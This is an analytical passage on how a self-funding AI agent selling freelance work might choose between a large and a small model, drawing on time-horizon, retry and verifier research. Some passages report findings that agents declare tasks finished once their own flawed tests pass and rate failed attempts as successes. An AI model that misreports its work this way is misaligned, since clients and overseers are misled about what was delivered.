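| Jobs | Expected earnings per job | $63 | $70 | Opus 5.5 |
| Starting money | Expected earnings from the first $50 | $1,260 | $211 | Ergo |
| Clock time | Expected earnings per agent-hour | $264 | $84 | Ergo |

The second row assumes the agent spends its $50 before any client pays. It can attempt 20 jobs on Ergo but only three on Opus 5.5. Cheaper attempts also reduce the risk of going broke. An agent with $16 can afford one job on Opus 5.5 and has a 15% chance of failing it, which would leave it with less than a dollar. On Ergo it can afford six jobs, and if failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is about 0.2%.

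Expensive bidding can reverse this result. An agent that is short of money should choose the model with the lower (c + F)/p, which is equal for the two models when F, the cost of winning a job, is about $40. Above that, Opus 5.5 returns more per dollar because each failure on Ergo wastes an expensive bid. The shortage of money may also be brief, since one $100 fee pays for six more jobs on Opus 5.5. An agent might therefore start on a small model and move to a large one after its first few sales.

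Ergo's hourly advantage comes from its speed. It makes 3.5 attempts in the time Opus 5.5 needs for one, and completes about 2.7 times as many acceptable jobs. Opus would earn more per hour only if each failure cost at least $141 on top of the lost $100 fee. But the two models took equally long in Bien's test, so Ergo would have no speed advantage for an agent doing that sort of work. The Rundown AI notes that Ergo's advertised peak speeds depend on Amazon's optimised setup, so Ergo might be slower for an agent that ran the open weights elsewhere.

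Time is also the easiest of these limits to avoid. An agent that buys tokens from a provider can run several copies of itself at once, so time matters mainly when it rents a machine by the hour or has a deadline. A new agent will probably be short of money, which favours the small model. Once established, it will probably be short of jobs instead, since even one agent can do more work than it is likely to sell, and the large model becomes the better choice if the jobs pay enough.

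### Acceptance thresholds and reputation

So far, the payment has been the same for every model and the success rate has been fixed. In practice, a modest improvement in quality can produce a much larger increase in income, partly because clients accept or reject work as a whole.

Suppose a client pays only for work that scores at least 80 out of 100, and each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. An agent would be paid for 16% of its work if its model averages 70, and for 50% if its model averages 80. The second model's average is only a seventh higher, but the agent would be paid about three times as often.

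A client who accepts only perfect work might never pay an agent that runs on a small model. Arize, which sells tools for evaluating agents, discusses the results of AA-Briefcase, a test of 91 office tasks that Artificial Analysis published in June. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score and cost about $31 a task, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. At that rate, a client who paid only for perfect work would have had to pay about $1,000 per job just to cover the tokens. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, cost only $2.40 a task, but according to Arize, Fable 5 was the only model with a meaningful number of fully correct results.

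Few clients check every criterion, and both models now have successors. But the example shows why an agent should be careful with published success rates, since a client's standard may be stricter than the test's. Amazon also graded the quality of the models' code, giving Opus 5.5 a score of 49.6 and Ergo 32.1. Opus was ahead by 55% on quality, compared with 30% on AI SWE's pass rate. A client who reads the code as well as running it might reject more of Ergo's work than the pass rate suggests.

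If a more lenient client pays half the fee for flawed work, L is −V/2. Opus 5.5 would then earn more than Ergo only on jobs that pay more than about $128, twice the earlier threshold.

The need to keep a good reputation favours the large model. If a freelance site closed accounts after three failures, an agent on Ergo would complete an average of 5.7 jobs successfully before losing its account, and an agent on Opus 5.5 would complete 17.4. That is three times as many paid jobs, although Opus succeeds only 30% more often. At $50 a job, the agent on Ergo would earn about $260 before losing its account and the one on Opus about $560, even though the agent on Ergo earned slightly more per job at that price.

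The three-strike rule is hypothetical, and it would matter little to an agent that could open a new account for free. Where accounts are hard to replace, L should include their value. Zellinger and Thomson estimate a similar loss in medicine. They put the cost of a malpractice suit at about $500,000 and calculate that roughly one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit, so the average error costs a doctor about $333. An agent could do the same calculation for its account. If one failure in 50 led to the loss of an account worth $1,000 in future earnings, L would rise by $20.

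Better reviews may also help an agent win more of the jobs it bids for, which lowers F, or charge more, which raises V. Comparing the models at equal V and F would then understate what an agent earns with the large model.

### When one weak part spoils the product

Many clients buy a piece of something larger, such as one module of a program or one chapter of a manual. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) analyses products made from such pieces. The title refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one type, the O-rings, malfunctioned in cold weather.

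In Kremer's model, a product requires n tasks, and each worker has a quality q between 0 and 1. This is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after the worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins the product 5% of the time, or someone whose work always lowers its value by 5%. Leaving aside capital and the number of workers, the expected value of the product is

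maximum value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Because the workers' qualities multiply, small differences in quality have large effects on the product's value. Ten workers with a q of 0.90 produce 35% of the maximum value, while ten with a q of 0.95 produce 60%. Improving each worker by about 6% therefore raises the product's value by more than 70%. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within one product, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

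Reliability is therefore worth most to clients whose other suppliers are reliable. Suppose a product is worth $1,000 if all ten of its parts work, and an agent supplies one of them. If each of the other nine parts has a 95% chance of working, switching the agent from Ergo's success rate to Opus 5.5's adds about $125 to the product's expected value. If each has an 80% chance, the switch adds only $27. Clients with reliable suppliers can thus pay a larger premium for the better model, and an agent might collect part of that premium in its fee. Kremer uses the same reasoning to explain why highly skilled workers end up in the same firms and why wages rise steeply with skill.

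In the theory, weaker producers can also work together on simpler or lower-quality products. Kremer's examples include restaurants of different standards and garments with slight flaws, which sell at half price. When workers perform tasks in sequence and can spot a ruined item before continuing, late mistakes destroy more value than early ones. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, but Rembrandt painted the face and hands. A small model might likewise sell early drafts or data collection, where the client can discard a bad result before building on it.

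Multiplication is an idealisation, since clients can often repair or replace a bad part. A client who has to check every part will also pay less for it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies how firms should divide a sequence of steps between people and AI. In one example, a data scientist has an AI system find data, analyse it and draft a report, then checks only the report. Checking takes the same effort whether the system did all three steps or just the last one, but the chance of an error grows with each step it takes on. A firm will hand over the longer chain only if the AI is reliable enough at every step.

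Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on how people use AI. The steps that people gave to AI tended to be next to one another, and people were more likely to use AI for a given type of step when they also used it for the neighbouring ones. An agent with a better model could therefore win whole projects, while one with a weaker model could sell only separate pieces. But the gains come unevenly, because an agent may earn hardly any more with a better model until the model is good enough for clients to trust it with a longer chain of steps.

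## How do errors compound on long tasks?

One bad step can spoil a long job, even when the same model does every step. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of completing all n steps is rⁿ. The table includes lengths of 60 and 480 steps because, in the earlier example, the agent took 60 rounds to do an hour of human work and 480 to do eight hours.

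| Success at each step | 60 steps | 100 steps | 480 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 55% | 37% | 0.8% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 90% | 62% | 37% |

In a test of 100 single steps, these two models would differ by about one mistake on average, but on the 480-step job, the better model succeeds 77 times as often. Its chance of success stays above one half for 693 steps, compared with 69 for the other model, because it makes a tenth as many mistakes.

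However, most mistakes in real work don't ruin the task. A coding agent that breaks a program can run the tests, see the failure and repair it. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and it succeeds as often as an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs nothing. Repairs add little work if the agent notices its mistakes quickly. Over 1,000 steps it would make about ten mistakes, and if repairing each one takes five extra steps, the job grows by about 5%. If it notices a mistake 300 steps later, it may lose all the work that depended on that step.

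### Experiments on long execution

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how long models can keep doing a task when every step is easy. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

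The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69. Within each family, the larger models lasted much longer than the smaller ones, even though most of them did about equally well on the first step.

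The models' accuracy also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. Even with a flawless history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history by itself lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added mistakes to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors probably continues with more errors.

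Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 handled 100 turns of error-free history almost perfectly, but they too became less accurate when the history contained mistakes. Reasoning before each answer solved this problem for the Qwen3 models that did it, which were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the history also helped models that did not reason, but asking them to check their answers helped only partly.

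An agent running on a small model can make itself somewhat more reliable by paying for more reasoning tokens or by restarting from a short, correct summary of its work.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave reasoning models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the error rate this implies, assuming mistakes are equally likely at every step.

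| Model (2025) | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than 0.2 percentage points on a single step, but GPT-5 could manage a list 18 times as long.

An agent with ordinary tools would write a short script for this task and make no mistakes. Models also got no credit for correcting themselves, which is much of what a working agent does. However, Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests too, including WebShop, in which a model shops on a simulated website.

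### A constant risk of failure

Real jobs don't come divided into equal steps, so researchers usually measure their length by the time a person would need. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of work, given that none has happened yet. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

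P = 2^(−t/T)

where T is its time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Clients often want better than even odds of success, and the formula gives the longest task an agent can do at any level of reliability. The horizon for 80% success is about a third of T, for 90% about a seventh, and for 99% about a seventieth. If T is five hours, the agent could offer 99% reliability only on jobs of up to about four minutes.

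Ord compared this curve with METR's original results on 170 tasks, most of them in software and research. Ord's curve has one adjustable number for each model where METR's had two, but it fitted about as well overall, better for some models and worse for others. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the shorter horizon to the longer is 0.25, which is close to the 0.32 Ord's curve predicts, given how noisy the data were.

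Human success rates did not fit the curve. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human data mixed people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

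### Does the risk fall as the work proceeds?

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out. It adds one number, the shape k:

P = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the work proceeds when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February that his constant hazard rate was probably wrong, because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

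The next table compares three workers with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.7 | k = 0.37, as for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T | 93% | 87% | 74% |
| Half of T | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2T | 25% | 32% | 41% |
| 4T | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| 8T | 0.4% | 5% | 22% |

A lower k improves the odds of success on tasks longer than the horizon and worsens them on shorter ones. This hurts an agent that earns its income from short jobs it must do reliably. With a five-hour horizon and a k of 0.7, it could offer 99% reliability only on jobs that take a person about 43 seconds or less.

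Nobody knows whether that figure is right. According to Ord, METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The two curves are close in the middle, where METR has most of its data, and differ at the ends. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Even a well-measured curve would not prove that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose an agent has a ten-hour horizon on half the tasks on a site and a one-hour horizon on the other half, with a constant hazard on each task. Across all the tasks, it survives the first hour 72% of the time. If it has survived five hours, it survives the sixth 91% of the time, because nearly all the tasks it is still working on are ones with the ten-hour horizon. The risk seems to fall although it hasn't changed on any single task.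 Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved that any Weibull curve with a k below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards.

Zhao used repeated attempts at the same task to examine whether the hazard changes as a task goes on. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a two-hour task should both succeed as often as a single attempt at a four-hour task. Both should succeed more often than that if the hazard rises during a task, and less often if it falls. In METR's data, all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

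None of the models Zhao analysed showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In METR's older data, all five frontier models showed signs of a rising one. In the newer data, those signs depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and they disappeared for all ten frontier models when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. A rising hazard could mean that errors build on each other, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

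An agent pricing a single attempt at an unfamiliar job needs only the average success rate, so it can use the Weibull curve whatever causes the curve's shape. The cause matters after a failed attempt, because a retry is less likely to work if tasks differ widely in difficulty.

### How far to trust the time horizons

All these curves depend on METR's estimates of how long its tasks take people. About four software engineers typically attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks in the newer set and used an expert's estimate instead.

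They also estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI models and compared this with how long it takes a human. Difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters most for small models, because many may have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes on difficult kinds of work. A slightly better model could then appear to have a far longer horizon while winning its owner few extra jobs.

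METR had few long tasks, even after its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

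METR believes its human times are probably too long for someone who knows the project well, because the people it hired started each task with no background. This matters less for a self-funding agent, because its rivals on a freelance site would usually be new to the client's project too.

Automatic scoring is a greater problem. Agents did substantially worse when METR graded their work as a whole, which is closer to what a client does.

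### The latest horizons

On November 20, METR published new results on much longer tasks than before in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete, called their time horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025.

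The horizon at 80% success is much shorter than the horizon at 50%. For GPT-5 it was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of the 50% horizon (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Zhao's fits imply that the 80% horizon was at most a quarter of the 50% horizon for nine of the ten frontier models in METR's newer data. If GPT-6 Astra follows the same pattern, it can do jobs of up to about ten hours at 80% reliability. The gap between the two horizons may also be growing. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, pointed out that Opus 4.6 was far ahead of the earlier trend at 50% but close to it at 80%, and that some METR staff suspected noise in the 50% figure.

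There are fewer horizon estimates for open-weight models, and they are older. In 2025, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024, a lag of roughly six to nine months. METR added the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking that November, but no other open-weight model in the next six months. *louismegatron's Shortform* notes that the newer dataset contained no Chinese models.

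If the lag is still six to nine months and horizons double every 3.6 months, the best open-weight models have horizons a third to a sixth as long as the frontier's, or about 7 to 13 hours. This is a rough guess. The gap on Artificial Analysis' harder tests suggests that the lag may have grown, and a model that fits on one GPU would have an even shorter horizon.

These figures apply to tidy software tasks. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine sets of tasks and found that models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing about as fast as the others, but were roughly two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap, since 75% of failures on OSWorld, one of the tests, were traced to them.

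METR gives no such multiple for messy work, where instructions are incomplete and success is a matter of judgement, but recent results suggest the drop is large. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

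Higher-paid tasks are not always harder. On SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relation between a job's price and the success of OpenAI's o1. An agent might therefore find well-paid jobs that a small model can do.

### When does the large model become cheaper?

With success rates that depend on length, it is possible to work out how long a job must be before the large model costs less per success. Suppose for now that an agent can retry as often as it likes, that each attempt is independent, and that it always notices a failure at no cost. Let R be the large model's cost per attempt divided by the small model's. The large model is cheaper per success once its success rate is more than R times the small model's:

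2^(−t/T_large) / 2^(−t/T_small) > R

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the crossover length:

t = log₂(R) / (1/T_small − 1/T_large)

For horizons of 1 and 5 hours and a 25-fold cost gap, this is 4.64 / (1 − 0.2), or about 5.8 hours. With a Weibull curve, the same steps give

t = [log₂(R) / (1/T_small^k − 1/T_large^k)]^(1/k)

and a k of 0.7 moves the crossover to about 15.7 hours. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular pair of models.

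The formula assumes that R is the same for jobs of every length. This is reasonable for models that take the same number of rounds, since the hourly costs of Fable 5.2 and V4.1 Flash rose by about the same proportion from a one-hour job to an eight-hour job.

At the crossover, the small model fails nearly every attempt. With a constant hazard, it succeeds on 1.8% of its attempts at a 5.8-hour job and needs 56 attempts on average. With the Weibull curve, it needs an average of 117 attempts at a 15.7-hour job. The small model looks competitive at these lengths only because the formula adds no penalty for dozens of failures. Imperfect checking would move the crossover to shorter jobs.

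The large model becomes the better choice much sooner if the client allows only one attempt. The next table assumes a constant hazard and the same horizons, with costs per human-equivalent hour of $0.20 for the small model and $5 for the large one. The last column applies the earlier rule that, if a failure loses only the fee, the large model earns more when the fee exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra success rate.

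| Length of job | Success, small | Success, large | Cost per success, small | Cost per success, large | Fee above which the large model earns more from one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 71% | 93% | $0.14 | $2.68 | $11 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 87% | $0.40 | $5.74 | $13 |
| 2 hours | 25% | 76% | $1.60 | $13 | $19 |
| 4 hours | 6% | 57% | $13 | $35 | $38 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 33% | $410 | $121 | $118 |

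For a two-hour job, the small model costs an eighth as much per success as the large model, but the large model earns more at any fee above $19. For the eight-hour job, neither model makes money at a fee below $121.

Prices affect the crossover less than horizons do. The crossover depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio, so doubling the ratio from 25 to 50 adds only an hour and a quarter to the 5.8 hours. On an eight-hour job, raising a model's horizon from one hour to five makes it succeed 84 times as often, which is worth more than a 25-fold price cut. *Agent Economics* makes the same comparison and finds a wider difference. On a 30-minute job, though, the longer horizon raises the success rate by only a third, so the price cut is worth far more.

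Growth in both horizons therefore helps the small model on jobs of a fixed length. Suppose the large model's horizon is now 40 hours, an open-weight model's is 8, and the large model costs 33 times as much, as Fable 5.2 does compared with V4.1 Flash at peak rates. The crossover with free retries then moves to about 50 hours, or 140 with a k of 0.7. On a single attempt at a two-hour job, the small model would succeed 84% of the time and the large one 97%. If the small model costs $0.14 an hour and the large one $4.70, the large model would earn more only if the job paid over $73.

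Shorter horizons favor the large model. If messy instructions made both horizons ten times shorter, the large model would earn more than the small one from the same two-hour job at any fee above $17. If the job involved operating a computer by sight and both horizons were 40 times shorter, the small model would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. It would need a fee of about $290 to break even, which is more than the $240 that one of Ord's human engineers would charge. The large model would succeed a quarter of the time and break even at $38.

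## Can a small model catch up by retrying and checking?

The crossover lengths above assume that an agent can retry without limit and always detects a failure. Both assumptions favour the small model, because it fails more often and so depends more on repeating or repairing failed work.

Rework is a loop in which the agent attempts the job and a verifier checks the result. The verifier can be a set of tests, another program, a model or a person. If the result fails, the agent either starts again from the original files or tries to repair the fault, and then has the new result checked. It repeats this until a result passes and can be delivered, or until another attempt isn't worth the price.

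If the verifier is free and never wrong, and attempts are independent, the average cost of a success is c/p, where c is the cost of an attempt and p is its chance of success. A small model that costs $0.20 an attempt and succeeds 30% of the time averages $0.67 per success. A large model that costs $5 an attempt and succeeds 80% of the time averages $6.25. Ten attempts with the small model cost $2 and have a 97% chance of at least one success, so on these assumptions they are cheaper and more reliable than one attempt with the large model.

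### Many cheap attempts against one expensive attempt

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested this strategy on mathematics and programming. They measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves in at least one attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs from real software projects, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

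Far fewer attempts were enough to beat the expensive models when all of them used the same agent software.

| Model | Attempts per fault | Faults solved | Total cost | Cost per solved fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

Newer models show the same pattern. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the one before. The open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash completed 51% of the chains per attempt, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. With eight attempts at each chain, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 78% of them at least once. But eight attempts would take about 27 times as many model calls as one attempt by Opus 5.5, so retrying would save money only if each GLM-5.3-Flash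 call were much cheaper.

In these comparisons, the benchmark's own grading tests identify the successful attempt. A freelance agent rarely has the client's acceptance test, so it must identify the good result itself. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) measured how much this matters for models small enough to run on a consumer device. They collected 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each of 100 command-line tasks, then had different models pick the best attempt at each task.

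| Who picks from Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% |
| GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model | 64.6% |
| A perfect verifier | 85.0% |

GLM-5.2 completed 72.8% of these tasks in a single attempt. The small model therefore produced enough good results to overtake GLM-5.2, but neither model could reliably identify them. On one task from a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes.

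### Why later attempts succeed less often

The formula c/p also assumes that every job is equally hard for the model. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the jobs are easy and half are hard, and a model succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Its first attempt completes half of all the jobs, but 90% of the failed jobs are hard. A second attempt at all the failed jobs succeeds only 18% of the time, which brings the total to 59%. If the model had a 50% chance on every job, two attempts would complete 75%.

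Huang also reanalysed four recorded runs of GPT-5 on 500 software faults. The table shows the chance of success on faults that all earlier attempts failed to fix.

| Attempt | Chance of success | Faults fixed so far | Cost per additional fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 59.7% | $0.70 |
| 2 | 16% | 66.1% | $3.02 |
| 3 | 7% | 68.5% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 5% | 70.0% | $10.14 |

Four independent attempts would have fixed 97% of the faults. Another attempt pays for itself only if the fee is higher than the figure in the last column, so a $5 job justifies a second attempt but not a third.

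Small models may have many jobs that they can almost never do. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding model never solved 59% of 263 tasks in 6 to 31 attempts at each. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives a similar example from competition mathematics. Llama-3-8B solved an average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. Its measured success rates on the individual problems implied only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128.

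An agent can avoid wasting money on such jobs by moving on to another job after a failure. In *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a small model solved 81% of a set of school mathematics questions when it switched questions after each failure, compared with 34% on the same budget when it stayed with each question until it succeeded.

A seller, however, must pay the acquisition cost F for each new job. At GPT-5's prices, a first attempt at a new job costs ($0.42 + F) / 0.597 per success. A second attempt at the old job is therefore cheaper per success if F is above about $1.40, and a fourth attempt is cheaper if F is above about $5.60. The more an agent must spend to find work, the more times it should retry a failed job before giving up.

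### When the verifier makes mistakes

Real verifiers accept some bad results and reject some good ones. Let a be the share of good results that a verifier accepts, and f the share of bad results that it accepts. An attempt then produces a good result that passes with probability pa, and a bad result that passes with probability (1 − p)f. If the agent delivers the first result that passes,

share of deliveries that are good = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

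The average number of attempts per delivery is 1 / (pa + (1 − p)f). More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change the share of passing results that are good.

The value of f can be high. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 proposed changes to Django, a web framework. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. At high effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong changes and Haiku 5.5 accepted 51%. Across all effort settings, the three models together rejected about 9% of the correct changes. A review by Opus cost about 9 cents on average, and one by Haiku cost half a cent.

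These errors were unusually hard to spot, since the ordinary tests had missed them. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. A reviewer would probably catch more of the cruder mistakes in a small model's work.

The next table uses the earlier example, with a small model that succeeds 30% of the time at $0.20 an attempt and a large one that succeeds 80% of the time at $5. Each check costs $0.09 and accepts 90% of good results. The last column shows the fee above which the large model earns more, assuming the agent loses only the fee when it delivers a bad result.

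| Bad results accepted (f) | Good deliveries, small | Good deliveries, large | Cost per delivery, small | Cost per delivery, large | Large model earns more above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 30% | 80% | $0.20 | $5.00 | $10 |
| 45% | 46% | 89% | $0.50 | $6.28 | $14 |
| 10% | 79% | 97% | $0.85 | $6.88 | $34 |
| 1% | 97% | 99.7% | $1.05 | $7.05 | $267 |

With a verifier that accepts 45% of bad results, more than half of the small model's deliveries are bad. If the verifier accepts only 10%, the small model delivers almost as reliably as the large one without checking, at about a sixth of the cost. Checking therefore helps the small model more than the large one, and the quality of the verifier can matter as much as the choice of model.

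The small model still never matches the large one's quality when both use the same verifier. The odds that a delivery is good are p/(1 − p) × a/f, and a/f is the same for both models, so the large model's odds stay 9.3 times as high. To catch up, the small model would need a verifier that accepts bad results 9.3 times less often.

### Why a weak model may never catch up

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on short programming exercises. They used each exercise's basic tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set to find which accepted programs were wrong. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the basic tests and then fail the hidden ones. In many cases, a weaker model could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of its accepted programs were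 wrong.

Extra attempts can also do harm when jobs differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy exercises, which make up 58% of the total, and on 13% of attempts at hard ones. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through the example gives these chances for each attempt, if the verifier rejected all the earlier ones:

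| Attempt | Exercise is hard | Agent delivers a good program | Agent delivers a bad program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

From the third attempt on, a bad delivery is more likely than a good one. If a bad delivery costs as much as a good one earns, the agent should stop after two attempts, even if its tokens are free. In the experiments, when a bad program cost four times what a good one earned, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models examined. When a bad program cost even more, making no attempts was sometimes best.

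Iyengar's results complicate this comparison because a strong model's mistakes can be harder to detect. The basic tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a weak model writes so many more wrong programs that they can make up a larger share of those that pass, even if the tests reject most of them. In the example with success rates of 30% and 80%, the large model's accepted results would be correct less often than the small model's only if the verifier accepted the large model's bad results at more than 9.3 times the rate it accepted the small model's.

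Stroebl and colleagues studied fresh attempts at short exercises with human-written tests. An agent that can repair its work may do better, because it can learn something about the fault from a failed test. Cuadron and Gupta told agents that their work had failed and allowed them one repair. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes, or between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. Giving the message without the test's name after every failed request raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

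### Why models miss their own mistakes

A small agent that checks its own work to save money may miss a mistake, because the misunderstanding that caused the mistake can also affect the check. For example, a model that misreads an instruction may write a test for the wrong behaviour, and its program will pass. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents usually declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. When the researchers had models judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

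Models also seem to be worse at noticing their own errors than others'. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) put identical errors in a model's own answer and in text from a user. Of the errors that models could correct in the user's text, they failed to correct an average of 64.5% in their own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that all six models it tested on medical images accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models'. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore proposes checking work in a fresh session, where the model doesn't see it as its own. That may remove the bias, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

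Asking other models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

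More checks by the same group of judges can make the results worse. Iyengar found that at least six of eight models accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. Using the majority verdict of nine checks instead of a single check raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. Nine checks improved the results on a set of difficult science questions, where the judges shared fewer mistakes.

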